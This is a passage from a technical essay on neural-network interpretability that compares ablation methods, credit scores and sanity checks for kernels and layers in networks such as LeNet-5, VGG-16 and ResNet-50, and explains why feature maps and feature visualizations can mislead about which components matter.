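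In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call these two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the image, while spoofing inserts false or inconsistent information. To keep spoofing as small as possible, they replace a component's output with the constant a* that minimizes the average loss between the altered and the original output.

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the best constant. The expected loss from a random replacement is the average of the losses its possible values would cause as constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest loss in it. Any extra damage from using zeros, averages or random inputs must therefore be spoofing.

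The extra damage can be large. Li and Janson tested GPT-2-small on sentences that it has to complete with a person's name. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of that under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under average ablation and 17.7% of that with a random other input. They also compared each method with a more careful replacement, the component's output for the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation, so the choice of method affects the ranking of components as well as the size of their scores.

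The best constant has no simple formula, so finding it takes a small training run for each component. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate computations inside language models, starts from the average and allows up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent. To compute Shapley values, one would also have to decide whether to find new constants for every set of kernels.

Optimal ablation measures how well the network could do without the information from a component. The kernel that always outputs 10 gets a score of zero, which is right if its constant effect can be added to the next layer's bias. Without this adjustment, deleting the kernel does all the damage that zero ablation predicts.

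Evidence is mixed on how much the choice between zeros and averages matters. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that averages do more damage than zeros in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, even with a separate average for each position in the feature map. Ghorbani and Zou preferred averages because they preserve the typical strength of the signal. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) offers a partial explanation from language models. In five models whose average activations were close to zero, the damage from zeros and the damage from averages had a correlation of at least 0.988. In GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

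Some conclusions stay the same when ablation replaces activations with something other than zero. Shah and colleagues halved the activations of ablated kernels in ResNet-18 instead of setting them to zero, and the COAR scores computed this way still predicted the effects of zero ablation. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the same group of components in GPT-2 ranked first with both zeros and averages, although the sizes of the effects differed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) treats zero as an arbitrary value, so it repeats its main experiments with averages.

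The choice of replacement can also change which scoring method looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared methods for language models by replacing activations first with those from another input, then with zeros. Gradient-based methods that had done well in the first comparison did much worse in the second. Repeating the 22 single ablations in C1 and C3 of LeNet-5 with each type of replacement would take little compute and would show whether the ranking of kernels depends on the replacement.

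## How can a credit score be checked?

Two scores can disagree without either being wrong, so a check has to compare a score with something the score should predict. Liang and colleagues relied on agreement with the network's design, which tests only whether a score is plausible. The table lists checks that help assess whether a score is faithful and, for each check, a bad score that could pass it.

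| Check | What passing shows | A bad score that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate every component and compare | The score predicts the effects of that type of ablation | One that fails for other types of ablation |
| Plant a component with a known role | The method handles that role correctly | One that fails for roles nobody planted |
| Compare with a random choice | The score contains some information | One that identifies the right layer but not the right kernels |
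| Score an untrained network | The scores depend on what training changed | A fresh set of random numbers |
| Train the network again | The ranking isn't an accident of one training run | The number of weights in each layer |

### Ablating all 604 connections in a model of fly vision

The most direct check is to ablate each component, record the effects and compare them with the scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the mechanisms inside networks, recommends doing this on varied inputs and reporting the uncertainty. COAR extends the check to many components at once by reporting correlations for unseen sets of ablated kernels.

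In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) tested scores this way on flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's motion vision. Flyvis is a recurrent network, in which units feed back into one another and their activity changes over time. Its developers trained it to estimate motion in video, not to classify images. Its wiring follows the fly's anatomy, with 604 classes of connections between types of cells. All connections in a class share one trainable strength, much as a kernel reuses its weights across an image.

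Dhawan ablated each class in ten trained copies of flyvis and measured the change in two responses to moving stripes. In the main version, Dhawan replaced a connection's actual current with its average. The average came from movies with other directions of motion, because an average from the test movie would leak information about that movie.

The score was a first-order estimate, similar to activation times gradient. Its ordinary form estimates the effect of setting a connection to zero. The matched form multiplies the gradient by the difference between the actual current and its replacement. For example, if a kernel always outputs 10 and the gradient is 1, the ordinary score is 10, which is correct for zero ablation. The matched score for average ablation is 0, which is also correct, because replacing a constant output with its average changes nothing.

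| Agreement with the effects of average ablation | Ordinary score | Matched score |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, all 604 classes | 0.126 | 0.872 |
| Rank correlation, classes with the 100 largest effects | 0.132 | 0.783 |
| AUROC for the 20 largest effects | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| Share of the true top 20 in the score's own top 20 | 49% | 66% |

AUROC is the probability that a class from the true top 20 scores higher than one from the rest. It can be high even when the rank correlation is low. If a score put the true top 20 first but ordered the classes at random within each group, its AUROC would be 1 but its rank correlation would be only about 0.10. The low correlation among the 100 largest effects shows that the ordinary score is also unreliable for effects large enough to matter.

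Even with an AUROC of 0.933, the ordinary score ranks an average of 39 less important classes above each member of the true top 20, so its own top 20 contains only about ten of those 20. The ordinary score is good enough to list candidates, but only the matched score gives usable estimates of the size of average ablation's effects.

Integrated gradients did worse than the first-order score, even when matched. Its rank correlations for the two responses were 0.565 and 0.385, compared with 0.884 and 0.860 for the first-order score. The comparison favors the first-order score because the test replaces one class at a time, while Dhawan's version of integrated gradients changes all 604 classes together along its path.

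Even a perfect ranking of single effects doesn't identify a set of connections that works on its own. Dhawan kept the top-ranked classes, set the rest to zero, and checked whether the network still responded correctly to at least six of eight clips. Reaching that threshold took a median of 320 classes when the ranking used the true effects, and all 604 when it used the first-order score.

### Direct contributions and the effects of replacement

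Reward models are language models that rate an answer with a number. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) ranked the 64 attention and dense sublayers of two reward models in two ways. Attribution measured how much each sublayer added directly to the rating. Patching replaced a sublayer's output for a good answer with its output for a worse one and measured the change in the rating. The average rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other.

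In one comparison, the last three dense sublayers had the largest attributions, while sublayers in the first two layers had the largest patching effects. An early sublayer, like the early layers of VGG, can matter mainly through its effect on later layers. According to Nadaf, patching late sublayers has little effect because other paths can compensate. This can't explain the result for the last sublayer, because only a normalization step and a weighted sum come after it. Part of the disagreement between attribution and patching may therefore come from how Nadaf set up the measurements. The averages are also rough, because they cover only three pairs of answers per model.

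First-order estimates can also miss components that matter when patched. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two causes in language models. One is saturation, where the gradient is close to zero but a large change would still have an effect. The other is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. For example, if the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9.5, the true total is 0.5. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 5% too large, at −9.975, the estimated total is 0.025, a twentieth of the true value.

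Kramár and colleagues reduce cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They use the scores to decide which components to patch first, then patch random groups of the rest to estimate how large any missed effects could be. The same procedure would suit VGG-16, while LeNet-5 is small enough that every kernel can be ablated.

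### Contributions that cancel

The number of components that matter depends on how we count contributions that oppose the output. Suppose two components contribute 8 and 4, ten contribute 1 each, and twelve contribute −1 each, so the output is 10. If we add components from largest to smallest in magnitude, taking positive ones first when tied, we need two to reach 90% of the output, ten to reach 90% of the positive contributions, and 21 to reach 90% of the sum of absolute values.

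Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, made the same three counts in a language model with 46,080 components. The median prediction needed 53 components by the first count, 11,974 by the second and 23,971 by the third. Oskin prefers the first because most of the opposing contributions cancel. But the components left out of a low count can still affect the output. In the small example, the top two contribute 12, and the other 22 lower the output to 10.

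Oskin also removed the top components and let the rest of the network recompute. The score of the predicted word fell by only 42% to 50% as much as the contributions implied, because the remaining components changed what they computed. Removing the top 128 components still changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 random ones changed at most 5%. Signed contributions identified components that mattered but overestimated the effect of removing them.

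### Planting kernels with known roles

Nobody knows the correct scores for a trained network in advance, but we can add components whose scores should be obvious. For example, we can give LeNet-5's C1 a seventh kernel with random weights and make C3 ignore its feature map. The new kernel should get no credit, like the useless fourth unit in the network that computes a maximum, but weight norm and mean activation both give it some.

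The determinant also fails this test if we take the layer's matrix as given. Adding rows to a matrix like C1's can raise its volume factor but never lower it, so a useless kernel can increase the whole layer's credit.

We can also split a C1 kernel into two identical copies and halve the weights that C3 applies to each copy's map. This leaves the network's function unchanged, so if a score divides up the output, the two copies' scores should add up to the original kernel's score. Activation times gradient passes this check, but weight norm fails it because it gives each copy the full original score.

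Harder tests plant components that interact. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) uses an artificial task in which a component's individual importance differs from its importance in combination with others. Planted roles help find a method's mistakes, but a method that scores them all correctly could still fail on the less tidy roles kernels acquire in training.

### Random pruning

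A score should at least beat a random choice. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Recovering from Random Pruning* on VGG-16, which had 69% accuracy on ImageNet. They removed the same share of kernels from every layer, working backwards from the last convolution layer and retraining after each layer. They then retrained the whole network for 12 passes through a tenth of the training data.

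| Score used to choose kernels | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% |
| Weight norm | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% |
| Mean activation | 65.2% | 57.0% | 40.9% |
| Share of zeros | 64.7% | 56.4% | 42.2% |
| Entropy | 64.1% | 54.9% | 40.5% |
| Entropy × mean activation | 63.7% | 55.0% | 40.1% |
| Gradient | 63.6% | 54.3% | 37.9% |

Only weight norm beat random pruning at all three levels of pruning. When Mittal and colleagues removed half of the kernels and retrained on all the data, random pruning reached 67.0% and weight norm 67.6%. In ResNet-50, random pruning was slightly better than weight norm in all six comparisons. They also pruned VGG-16 for a task with only 52 of the 1,000 categories. A gradient score computed from images of those categories did worse than random pruning at every level.

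They conclude that networks recover because the remaining kernels can adapt, and that the choice of score has little to do with it. Recovery is therefore weak evidence of what a deleted kernel did in the original network. Suppose kernels A and B both respond to the same stroke, but the next layer gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0, so only A affects the output. If we delete A, retraining can raise B's weight to 1 and restore the output completely. Recovery measures how easily the network can replace A, which is useful for pruning but doesn't show how much A contributed.

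Accuracy before retraining is a better test. Mittal and colleagues measured it after pruning each layer and found that random pruning did no more damage than the other methods, except in the first four layers, where pruning by weight norm did less. But they pruned each layer only after pruning and retraining all the later ones, so this doesn't fully test the scores in the original network. When Ancona and colleagues pruned VGG16 without any retraining, Shapley values clearly beat a random order.

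The random components should also resemble the ones that the score selects. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recommends drawing components of the same kind from the same layers, because some components matter for almost anything a network does. In VGG-16, the first four layers contain only 9% of the kernels, so a random draw from the whole network would usually include few of them. If early kernels generally matter more, a score that ranks early layers higher could beat such a draw without distinguishing between kernels in the same layer.

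### Replacing trained weights with random ones

A score meant to describe what a network learned should change when we remove the learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test saliency maps, which score the pixels of an image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working backwards layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also randomized individual layers while leaving the others trained.

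Maps made from plain gradients changed substantially, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps throughout. Adebayo and colleagues compare the guided backpropagation maps to the output of an edge detector, which highlights sharp transitions in an image without using a trained network.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original ones. This happens because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. If four pixels have values of 0, 0, 9 and 9, one set of random gradients might give scores of 0, 0, 9 and −9, and another 0, 0, 9 and 9. The sizes are identical, but the correlation between the signed scores is zero.

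In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images of digits with randomly shuffled labels until it had memorized the labels. The network's guided backpropagation maps still highlighted most of the digit, so a map can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing general about digits.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so highlighting the digit may be correct for both a trained and a random network. They therefore made tasks in which only part of the image mattered. In one, each image paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that passing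 may not be enough to separate good methods from bad ones. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that some results depend on how one randomizes the weights.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a method can also do well in the randomization test just because its maps are noisy. Two unrelated noisy maps hardly resemble each other, so noise gets nearly the best possible result. Guided backpropagation did worse than gradients in this test, but clearly better when they blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the effect on the network's output.

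A faithful score may also stay the same after a layer is randomized if the network still computes nearly the same thing. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, the outputs stayed similar because the skip connection carried most of the signal. Similarly, if resetting an ambient layer barely changes what the network computes, the scores of other components should barely change either.

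Strongly active kernels also tend to keep their influence when the layers above them are randomized. If two kernels have activations of 10 and 0.5, and their outgoing weights are drawn from the same normal distribution centered on zero, the less active kernel makes the larger contribution only about 3% of the time. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only to check whether randomization affects a method's scores, not to rank methods by how much the scores change.

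### Randomization tests for LeNet-5

The test can also be used on kernels. *SUNY* (2023) applied it to explanations built from VGG16's kernels, and the maps for an example image changed clearly as more layers were randomized. For LeNet-5, we could score the trained network, randomize its layers from the output backwards, and recompute the scores after each step.

The weight norm, mean activation and share of zeros of a C1 kernel don't depend on later layers, so they would stay the same even if every layer above C1 were random and the network were guessing. C1's Koopman score would also stay the same, apart from variation due to the random matrices, because the method fits C1's matrix only to C1's inputs and outputs. These scores may describe C1, but they can't show how much it contributes to the network's answers.

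The ranking of LeNet-5's layers also needs to be compared with rankings from untrained copies of the network. If convolution layers came first and pooling layers last for most random starting weights, the ranking could still be right, because architecture affects what a layer can contribute, but it wouldn't be evidence about what the layers learned.

Repeating a test on an untrained network has changed conclusions elsewhere. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) tested how well a simple model could predict the properties of molecules from a network's internal numbers. For drug-likeness, the score was 0.586 with the trained network and 0.581 with an untrained one, so the trained network's score was not evidence that it had learned any chemistry. This control can also support a method. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for readable features in untrained versions of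 three language models and found none that were both specific and coherent.

Sometimes only an intervention can distinguish a good description of a network from a poor one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews tests of dictionaries, which are sets of directions that researchers use to describe a language model's activity. In a test of how well an automated system could interpret them, dictionaries with random directions scored 0.87 and trained ones scored 0.90. But the random ones were much worse when used to control a known computation in the model.

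### Training the network again

A ranking from one network may depend on that network's starting weights or the order of its training examples. Dhawan silenced the output of the fly model's main motion-detecting cells in 50 trained copies. Forty copies then responded correctly to at most two of eight clips, but two copies still got six right. When Dhawan silenced one cell type at a time in ten copies, one type ranked among the ten most influential in all ten copies, and another did in nine. Some components can therefore be important in almost every copy even though the copies differ in how much they rely on others.

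This comparison is possible because the cell types have fixed identities. Layers do too, so we could train LeNet-5 ten times and compare the layer rankings directly. Kernels are harder to compare because the third kernel of C1 in one copy may have the same function as the fifth in another. We would have to either match kernels by their weights or responses first, or compare only the spread of scores within each layer.

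It also matters whether each copy trained successfully. Oskin trained eight copies of a language model, and three were clearly worse at predicting text. All three scored higher than the five successful copies on a measure of how well a unit's weights reveal what activates it.

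## When do feature maps mislead about which kernels matter?

A feature map shows where and how strongly a kernel responds to an image, but not what later layers do with that response. A kernel can therefore produce a striking feature map yet hardly affect the network's output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* uses two terms from neuroscience to distinguish what drives a kernel's response from what the response does. The kernel's receptive field is what makes it respond, and its projective field is the effect of its response on later layers. The kernel's contribution depends on both, but a feature map reflects only the receptive field.

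Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make a similar distinction between information a network represents and information it uses. In their example from human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object.

Suppose four kernels feed one output, and we represent each feature map by its mean, as we did for kernels A, B and C.

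| Kernel | Mean activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| R | 2 | −1.5 | −3 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Kernel P has the brightest map but contributes nothing to the output, because the next layer multiplies it by zero. Kernels Q and R have equally bright maps, but Q raises the output by 4 and R lowers it by 3. Looking at the maps more carefully wouldn't reveal these differences, because the maps don't show the next layer's weights.

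### From numbers to pictures

Displaying a feature map as an image can hide how strong the response is. Software often rescales each map separately, so that its lowest value is black and its highest is white. A map with the values 0, 0.005 and 0.01 then looks the same as one with the values 0, 5 and 10. A map that varies only between 9.99 and 10.01 is shown with full contrast, although replacing it with a constant could have little effect on the next layer's output.

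Using one brightness scale for all the maps would solve this problem, but in a ReLU network each map's brightness would still depend on the arbitrary scale of its kernel's weights.

Whether a stroke appears white or black in a feature map also doesn't show whether it counts for or against a digit. In the 1998 LeNet-5, reversing the signs of a C1 kernel's weights and bias turns the picture of its map into a photographic negative. If we also reverse the sign of the coefficient that S2 applies to that map, S2's output stays the same.

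Redundancy is harder to spot because it involves several maps. If two kernels produce equally sharp pictures of the same stroke, both look important, even if the network would give the same answers with only one of them. Maps from a single input image can also mislead, because a kernel that responds mainly to closed loops can look useless on a 5 although the network may need it to recognize a 0.

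### Twelve kernels in LeNet-1

*The Importance of Filters*, a 2023 bachelor's thesis by Munovas, compared feature maps with Shapley values in LeNet-1, an earlier digit classifier much like LeNet-5. LeNet-1 has four kernels in its first convolution layer and twelve in its second. Munovas trained it on MNIST, then repeatedly deleted the second-layer kernel with the lowest Shapley value and recomputed the scores, without retraining the network.

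One version of the method estimated the Shapley values from 100 random orderings of the kernels. A hybrid version used more orderings as the number of kernels fell, and computed exact values once six were left. The table gives the areas under the accuracy and loss curves, which are roughly the average accuracy and loss over the pruning run.

| Choice of kernel to delete | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
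| Random | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Estimated Shapley value | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Hybrid | 0.79 | 0.37 |

With either Shapley method, accuracy didn't drop sharply until ten of the twelve kernels were gone, and some deletions improved performance. The network could evidently do without many of its second-layer kernels. Munovas had planned to look for this in the feature maps, but the second layer's maps turned out to be "far too abstract for analysis and discussion".

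Munovas therefore turned to the first layer, which the experiment hadn't pruned, and compared the maps of the kernels with the highest and lowest Shapley values. The highest-scoring kernel produced complete digits that looked drawn in a single stroke. The lowest-scoring kernel produced fragments, which people recognize as digits by mentally filling in the gaps. Munovas suggests that fragments of different digits look too similar to help the network tell the digits apart.

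Munovas calls this discussion "purely speculative", and there is good reason to agree. With only four kernels, there is a one in twelve chance that the kernel with the most complete digits would score highest and the one with the least complete digits lowest by chance alone. Munovas also chose completeness as the explanation after seeing the maps, and could have chosen many other visible differences instead.

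The explanation also assumes that a network needs complete shapes, as a human viewer might. But a kernel that copies its input produces a complete digit without detecting anything, and a useful left-edge detector shows only left edges. Munovas says that the first layer represents whole shapes and the deeper one represents edges, which reverses the usual account. One could test the explanation by training many copies of LeNet-1 and asking people who haven't seen the scores to rate how complete the first-layer maps look.

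Liang and colleagues likewise found only the maps from LeNet-5's first convolution layer easy to recognize. They also object that visualization is mainly limited to computer vision and offers no formal guarantee.

Maps become harder to read partly because they get smaller, until each C5 map is a single number and can't show a shape. The network still depends on C5 because its layers form a single chain. Liang and colleagues also rank the second convolution layer, whose maps are unreadable, above the dense layers. So even if their scores are correct, the readability of a layer's maps is a poor guide to its importance.

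### Activity and contribution in ResNet-50

CODEC (contribution decomposition), a 2026 method, analyzes kernels' contributions instead of their activations. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, it uses integrated gradients to calculate how much each kernel in selected blocks of ResNet-50 contributes to the network's top-scoring category. It then looks for groups of kernels that tend to contribute together.

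Contributions were more concentrated than activations at every layer measured. The comparison uses the Hoyer index, which is 0 if all kernels have values of equal size and 1 if only one kernel has a value other than zero. For n kernels, it is

(√n − Σ|x| / √Σx²) / (√n − 1).

Kernels P, Q, R and S have activations of 4, 2, 2 and 1. The activations sum to 9 and the square root of their summed squares is 5, so their index is (2 − 9/5) / (2 − 1) = 0.2. The kernels' contributions are 0, 4, −3 and 0, which give an index of 0.6. In ResNet-50, too, many kernels responded to an image without contributing much to the answer. Contributions also became more concentrated in deeper layers.

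Strongly active kernels could lower the winning category's score. Because ReLU makes activations zero or positive, an activation map doesn't show whether a kernel raises or lowers that score. In early layers, the same kernel often made large positive contributions at some positions and large negative ones at others. The sizes of a kernel's positive and negative contributions became less closely related in later layers.

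Ablation can test which kernels matter without relying on integrated gradients alone. To find kernels that matter for the category "black widow", the method selected the two kernel groups whose contributions best tracked images of that spider. Ablating the top 2% of kernels from these groups greatly reduced accuracy on black widows but left other categories largely unaffected. A network that kept only the selected kernels could accurately classify only black widows.

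In the same test across all 1,000 categories, selecting kernels by contribution eliminated a category with fewer ablations than selecting them by activation. Between the sixth and seventh blocks, ablation became much more effective at damaging only the chosen category. The method also worked for dogs, a broader group of categories. Removing the kernels associated with dogs from the later blocks left the network unable to classify dogs but had little effect on other images.

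These results favor contributions over activations for finding kernels that matter to a category. They don't show that CODEC finds them better than direct ablation or Shapley values, which weren't part of the comparison. A low contribution also doesn't prove that a kernel is dispensable, because integrated gradients divides the output among kernels and doesn't predict the effect of deleting each one.

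CODEC's results for ViT-B, a vision transformer, are the clearest evidence that activations can mislead. The components studied were positions in the list of numbers representing each image patch, rather than kernels. Groups based on activation tracked image categories more closely than groups based on contribution. But in the deeper half of the network, ablating the activation groups for a category hurt other categories more than the intended one. The components most active for a category apparently worked against recognizing it. Each layer's result came from six trials with ten categories and ten images per category, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

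*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* found that a unit's importance generally rose with its activation, although many highly active units had little importance. The total importance of all units in a task's representation correlated at 0.922 with their total activation. Activation can therefore indicate how many units a task relies on, but it is a poor guide to which ones.

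Pictures of LeNet-5's feature maps would be more informative if each value were multiplied by the gradient of the output at that position. Using one scale for all kernels and different colors for positive and negative values would show which responses support the answer and which oppose it. But display choices can still hide information. CODEC's pictures of the pixels behind a contribution leave out negative values, rescale the rest to run from 0 to 1, multiply them by 7 and set everything above 1 to 1. A pixel at 15% of the maximum is therefore as bright as one at 100%.

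### The brightest patch and its cause

A feature map can also mislead about what in the image made a feature active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied this in CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer trained to match images with text. They examined features found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents another network's activity as a combination of a few recurring patterns. Although these features differ from convolution kernels, researchers often interpret both by looking at the image patches where they are most active.

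For one image, a feature that Han and colleagues call "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, so someone who looked only at that patch might have concluded that the feature detects floors. The researchers' method, CaFE (causal feature explanation), traces the activation back to the pixels and assigns each patch a share of the responsibility. It attributed the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the image. According to Han and colleagues, the feature becomes active only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together.

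The test of CaFE started with a blank image and added patches of the original in order of their importance to a feature. If the ranking is right, the feature's activation should recover quickly. In all the layers tested, patches chosen by CaFE restored it faster than patches chosen by their own activation. CaFE gave a modest gain even for features whose most active patches matched their meaning.

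Han and colleagues then inspected the first 100 features of each layer and counted those whose brightest patches didn't match the patches responsible. Such features were rare before the ninth layer and most common in layer 22, at about 14%. They judged the matches manually, which they acknowledge is subjective.

Transformers are especially prone to this problem because attention lets every patch affect every other patch. In LeNet-5, the cause of a bright spot must be closer, because a position in C1 depends on only a 5 by 5 patch of the image, and a position in C3 on a 14 by 14 patch. C3's maps therefore locate the cause only roughly, and a C5 unit can respond to anything in the 32 by 32 image.

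CaFE explains only why a feature is active, in terms of its receptive field. Finding out whether the "Despair" feature affects CLIP's output would require ablating it or calculating its contribution.

### Kernels that respond to one category

A kernel that responds only to 7s seems easy to understand, and it's natural to assume that the network needs it to recognize 7s. Researchers measure this kind of specialization with a selectivity index,

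(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the kernel's average activation for its preferred category and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A kernel that averages 9 for 7s and 1 for other digits has an index of 0.8. Multiplying its activations by ten doesn't change the index, so selectivity avoids the problem of arbitrary scale. But it still ignores the outgoing weights.

In 2018, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* compared how selective units are with the effect of ablating them. In a dense MNIST network, the rank correlation was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when ablated. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. In a ResNet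 trained on ImageNet, selective maps were also no more important than others.

The study measured selectivity only for whole categories, so it doesn't show whether selectivity for simpler features, such as edges, predicts importance. The selectivity index gives a low value to a kernel that carries a little information about many categories, but using mutual information, which takes such kernels into account, gave similar results.

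*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* replied the same year that overall performance hides what selective units do. In an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 types of places, ablating a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. Ablating a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50%. In the last convolution layer, more than half of the units each lowered accuracy by over 10% for at least one category when ablated.

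Selectivity predicted the largest accuracy drop in any single category well, but predicted the drop in overall accuracy poorly, so the two studies are compatible. A unit's clear response to beds is some evidence that it matters for rooms with beds, but little reason to rank it above other units for the network as a whole.

Ablation can't show whether a network had to become selective to perform well. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) tested this by adding a term to the training loss that rewards or penalizes the average selectivity of feature maps. Reducing selectivity raised the accuracy of a ResNet18 by more than 2% on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing it by a factor of about 2.5 didn't lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy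 in every network tested.

These experiments are convincing evidence that networks can classify images without highly selective kernels. They don't show that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective kernels, since training a network differently may change how it solves the task. Leavitt and Morcos also point out that earlier ablation studies could have underestimated the importance of selective units when other units could fill the same role. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study that ablated several units together and found selectivity mildly beneficial, but still warns against "the intuitive appeal of focusing on single neuron properties".

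*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the training data. A unit could therefore be selective because selectivity helped earlier in training, even if the finished network no longer depends on it. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts the category from a layer's activity, and it favors highly selective units. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) ablated the units that linear probes rank as most important and found only small losses in performance.

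Silencing whole groups of selective units has clearer effects. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle silenced such groups in networks trained on images without category labels. Silencing each group impaired a different kind of recognition. According to the Kempner Institute's *Contrastive Learning Explains the Emergence and Function of Visual Category Selectivity*, silencing the face-selective units made it harder to recognize dog breeds, for which faces are informative. Silencing scene-selective units impaired the recognition of places and large objects. Selectivity is thus a better guide to which images a group of units matters for than to how much a single unit matters.

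### Images designed to excite a unit

Many well-known pictures of what networks "see" are feature visualizations, not feature maps. A feature map shows a kernel's response to an existing image. An optimization procedure creates a feature visualization by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels to make a chosen unit as active as possible. The resulting image may look like feathers or eyes.

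In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that someone who can edit a network can make its feature visualizations depict almost anything. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier. The circuit distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that arise during optimization. It passes on the original unit's response to photographs but substitutes another unit's response to artificial images. If the original unit responds to feathers and the other to donuts, the visualization shows a donut, although the edited unit still responds to feathers in photographs.

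With this circuit on every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needs no classifier, adds units that are inactive for natural images but respond to the much stronger activations that optimization produces. Geirhos and colleagues used these units to give all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical visualizations without changing the network's accuracy.

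Few people will meet a network that someone has altered in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary Inception-V1. They fed it visualizations of the category units in its last layer and compared the resulting activity in earlier layers with the activity caused by photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same category scored 1 and two of different categories scored 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0, which means a visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an airplane would be. The similarity increased only in the last third.

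These images also can't fully show how a unit responds to other inputs. Suppose an image has a single pixel x between 0 and 1. One unit computes x, and another computes ReLU(20x − 19). Both return 0 at x = 0 and reach their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualizations are identical. But at x = 0.9, the first returns 0.9 and the second returns 0. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the most and least activating inputs isn't enough to reliably determine even whether another input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

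They recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network, but not to confirm hypotheses about it, and advise combining them with other methods. This criticism doesn't apply directly to feature maps, because both alterations leave a unit's response to natural images almost unchanged, so its feature maps for photographs would still be accurate. Feature maps mislead about importance because even an accurate map shows only how a unit responds, without showing what effect that response has.

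### What feature maps show reliably

The raw numbers in a feature map record exactly how a kernel responds to a particular image. In a few cases, they are enough to determine whether the kernel matters.

A dead kernel in a ReLU network outputs zero at every position of every test image, so removing it can't change the network's answer to any of them, whatever the outgoing weights are. The test images have to be varied, because a kernel that is inactive on the digit 5 may respond to the digit 0. Even a kernel that is inactive on the entire training set may respond to other images, as the added units in ResNet-50 show. In the 1998 LeNet-5, a dead kernel would usually output a constant other than zero, so the sign of one is a map that never varies. The network can do without such a kernel if the constant's effect is added to the next layer's biases.

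Feature maps can also mislead when one duplicates another. If one map is always exactly twice another, and both feed directly into the next convolution layer, we can delete the doubled map and add twice its outgoing weights to those of the other map without changing the network's function. For LeNet-5, the maps to compare are those after S2, because C3 receives them. In the 1998 version, for any pair of these maps, some C3 kernels receive only one, so merging the pair could require new connections.

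Correlating feature maps over many images is a safer way to find duplicate kernels than comparing the maps by eye, since two maps can look alike for an image of a 7 and differ for a 4. Correlations can show that two kernels carry the same information, but not which of them the network uses.

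## Do layers matter in the way their designers intended?

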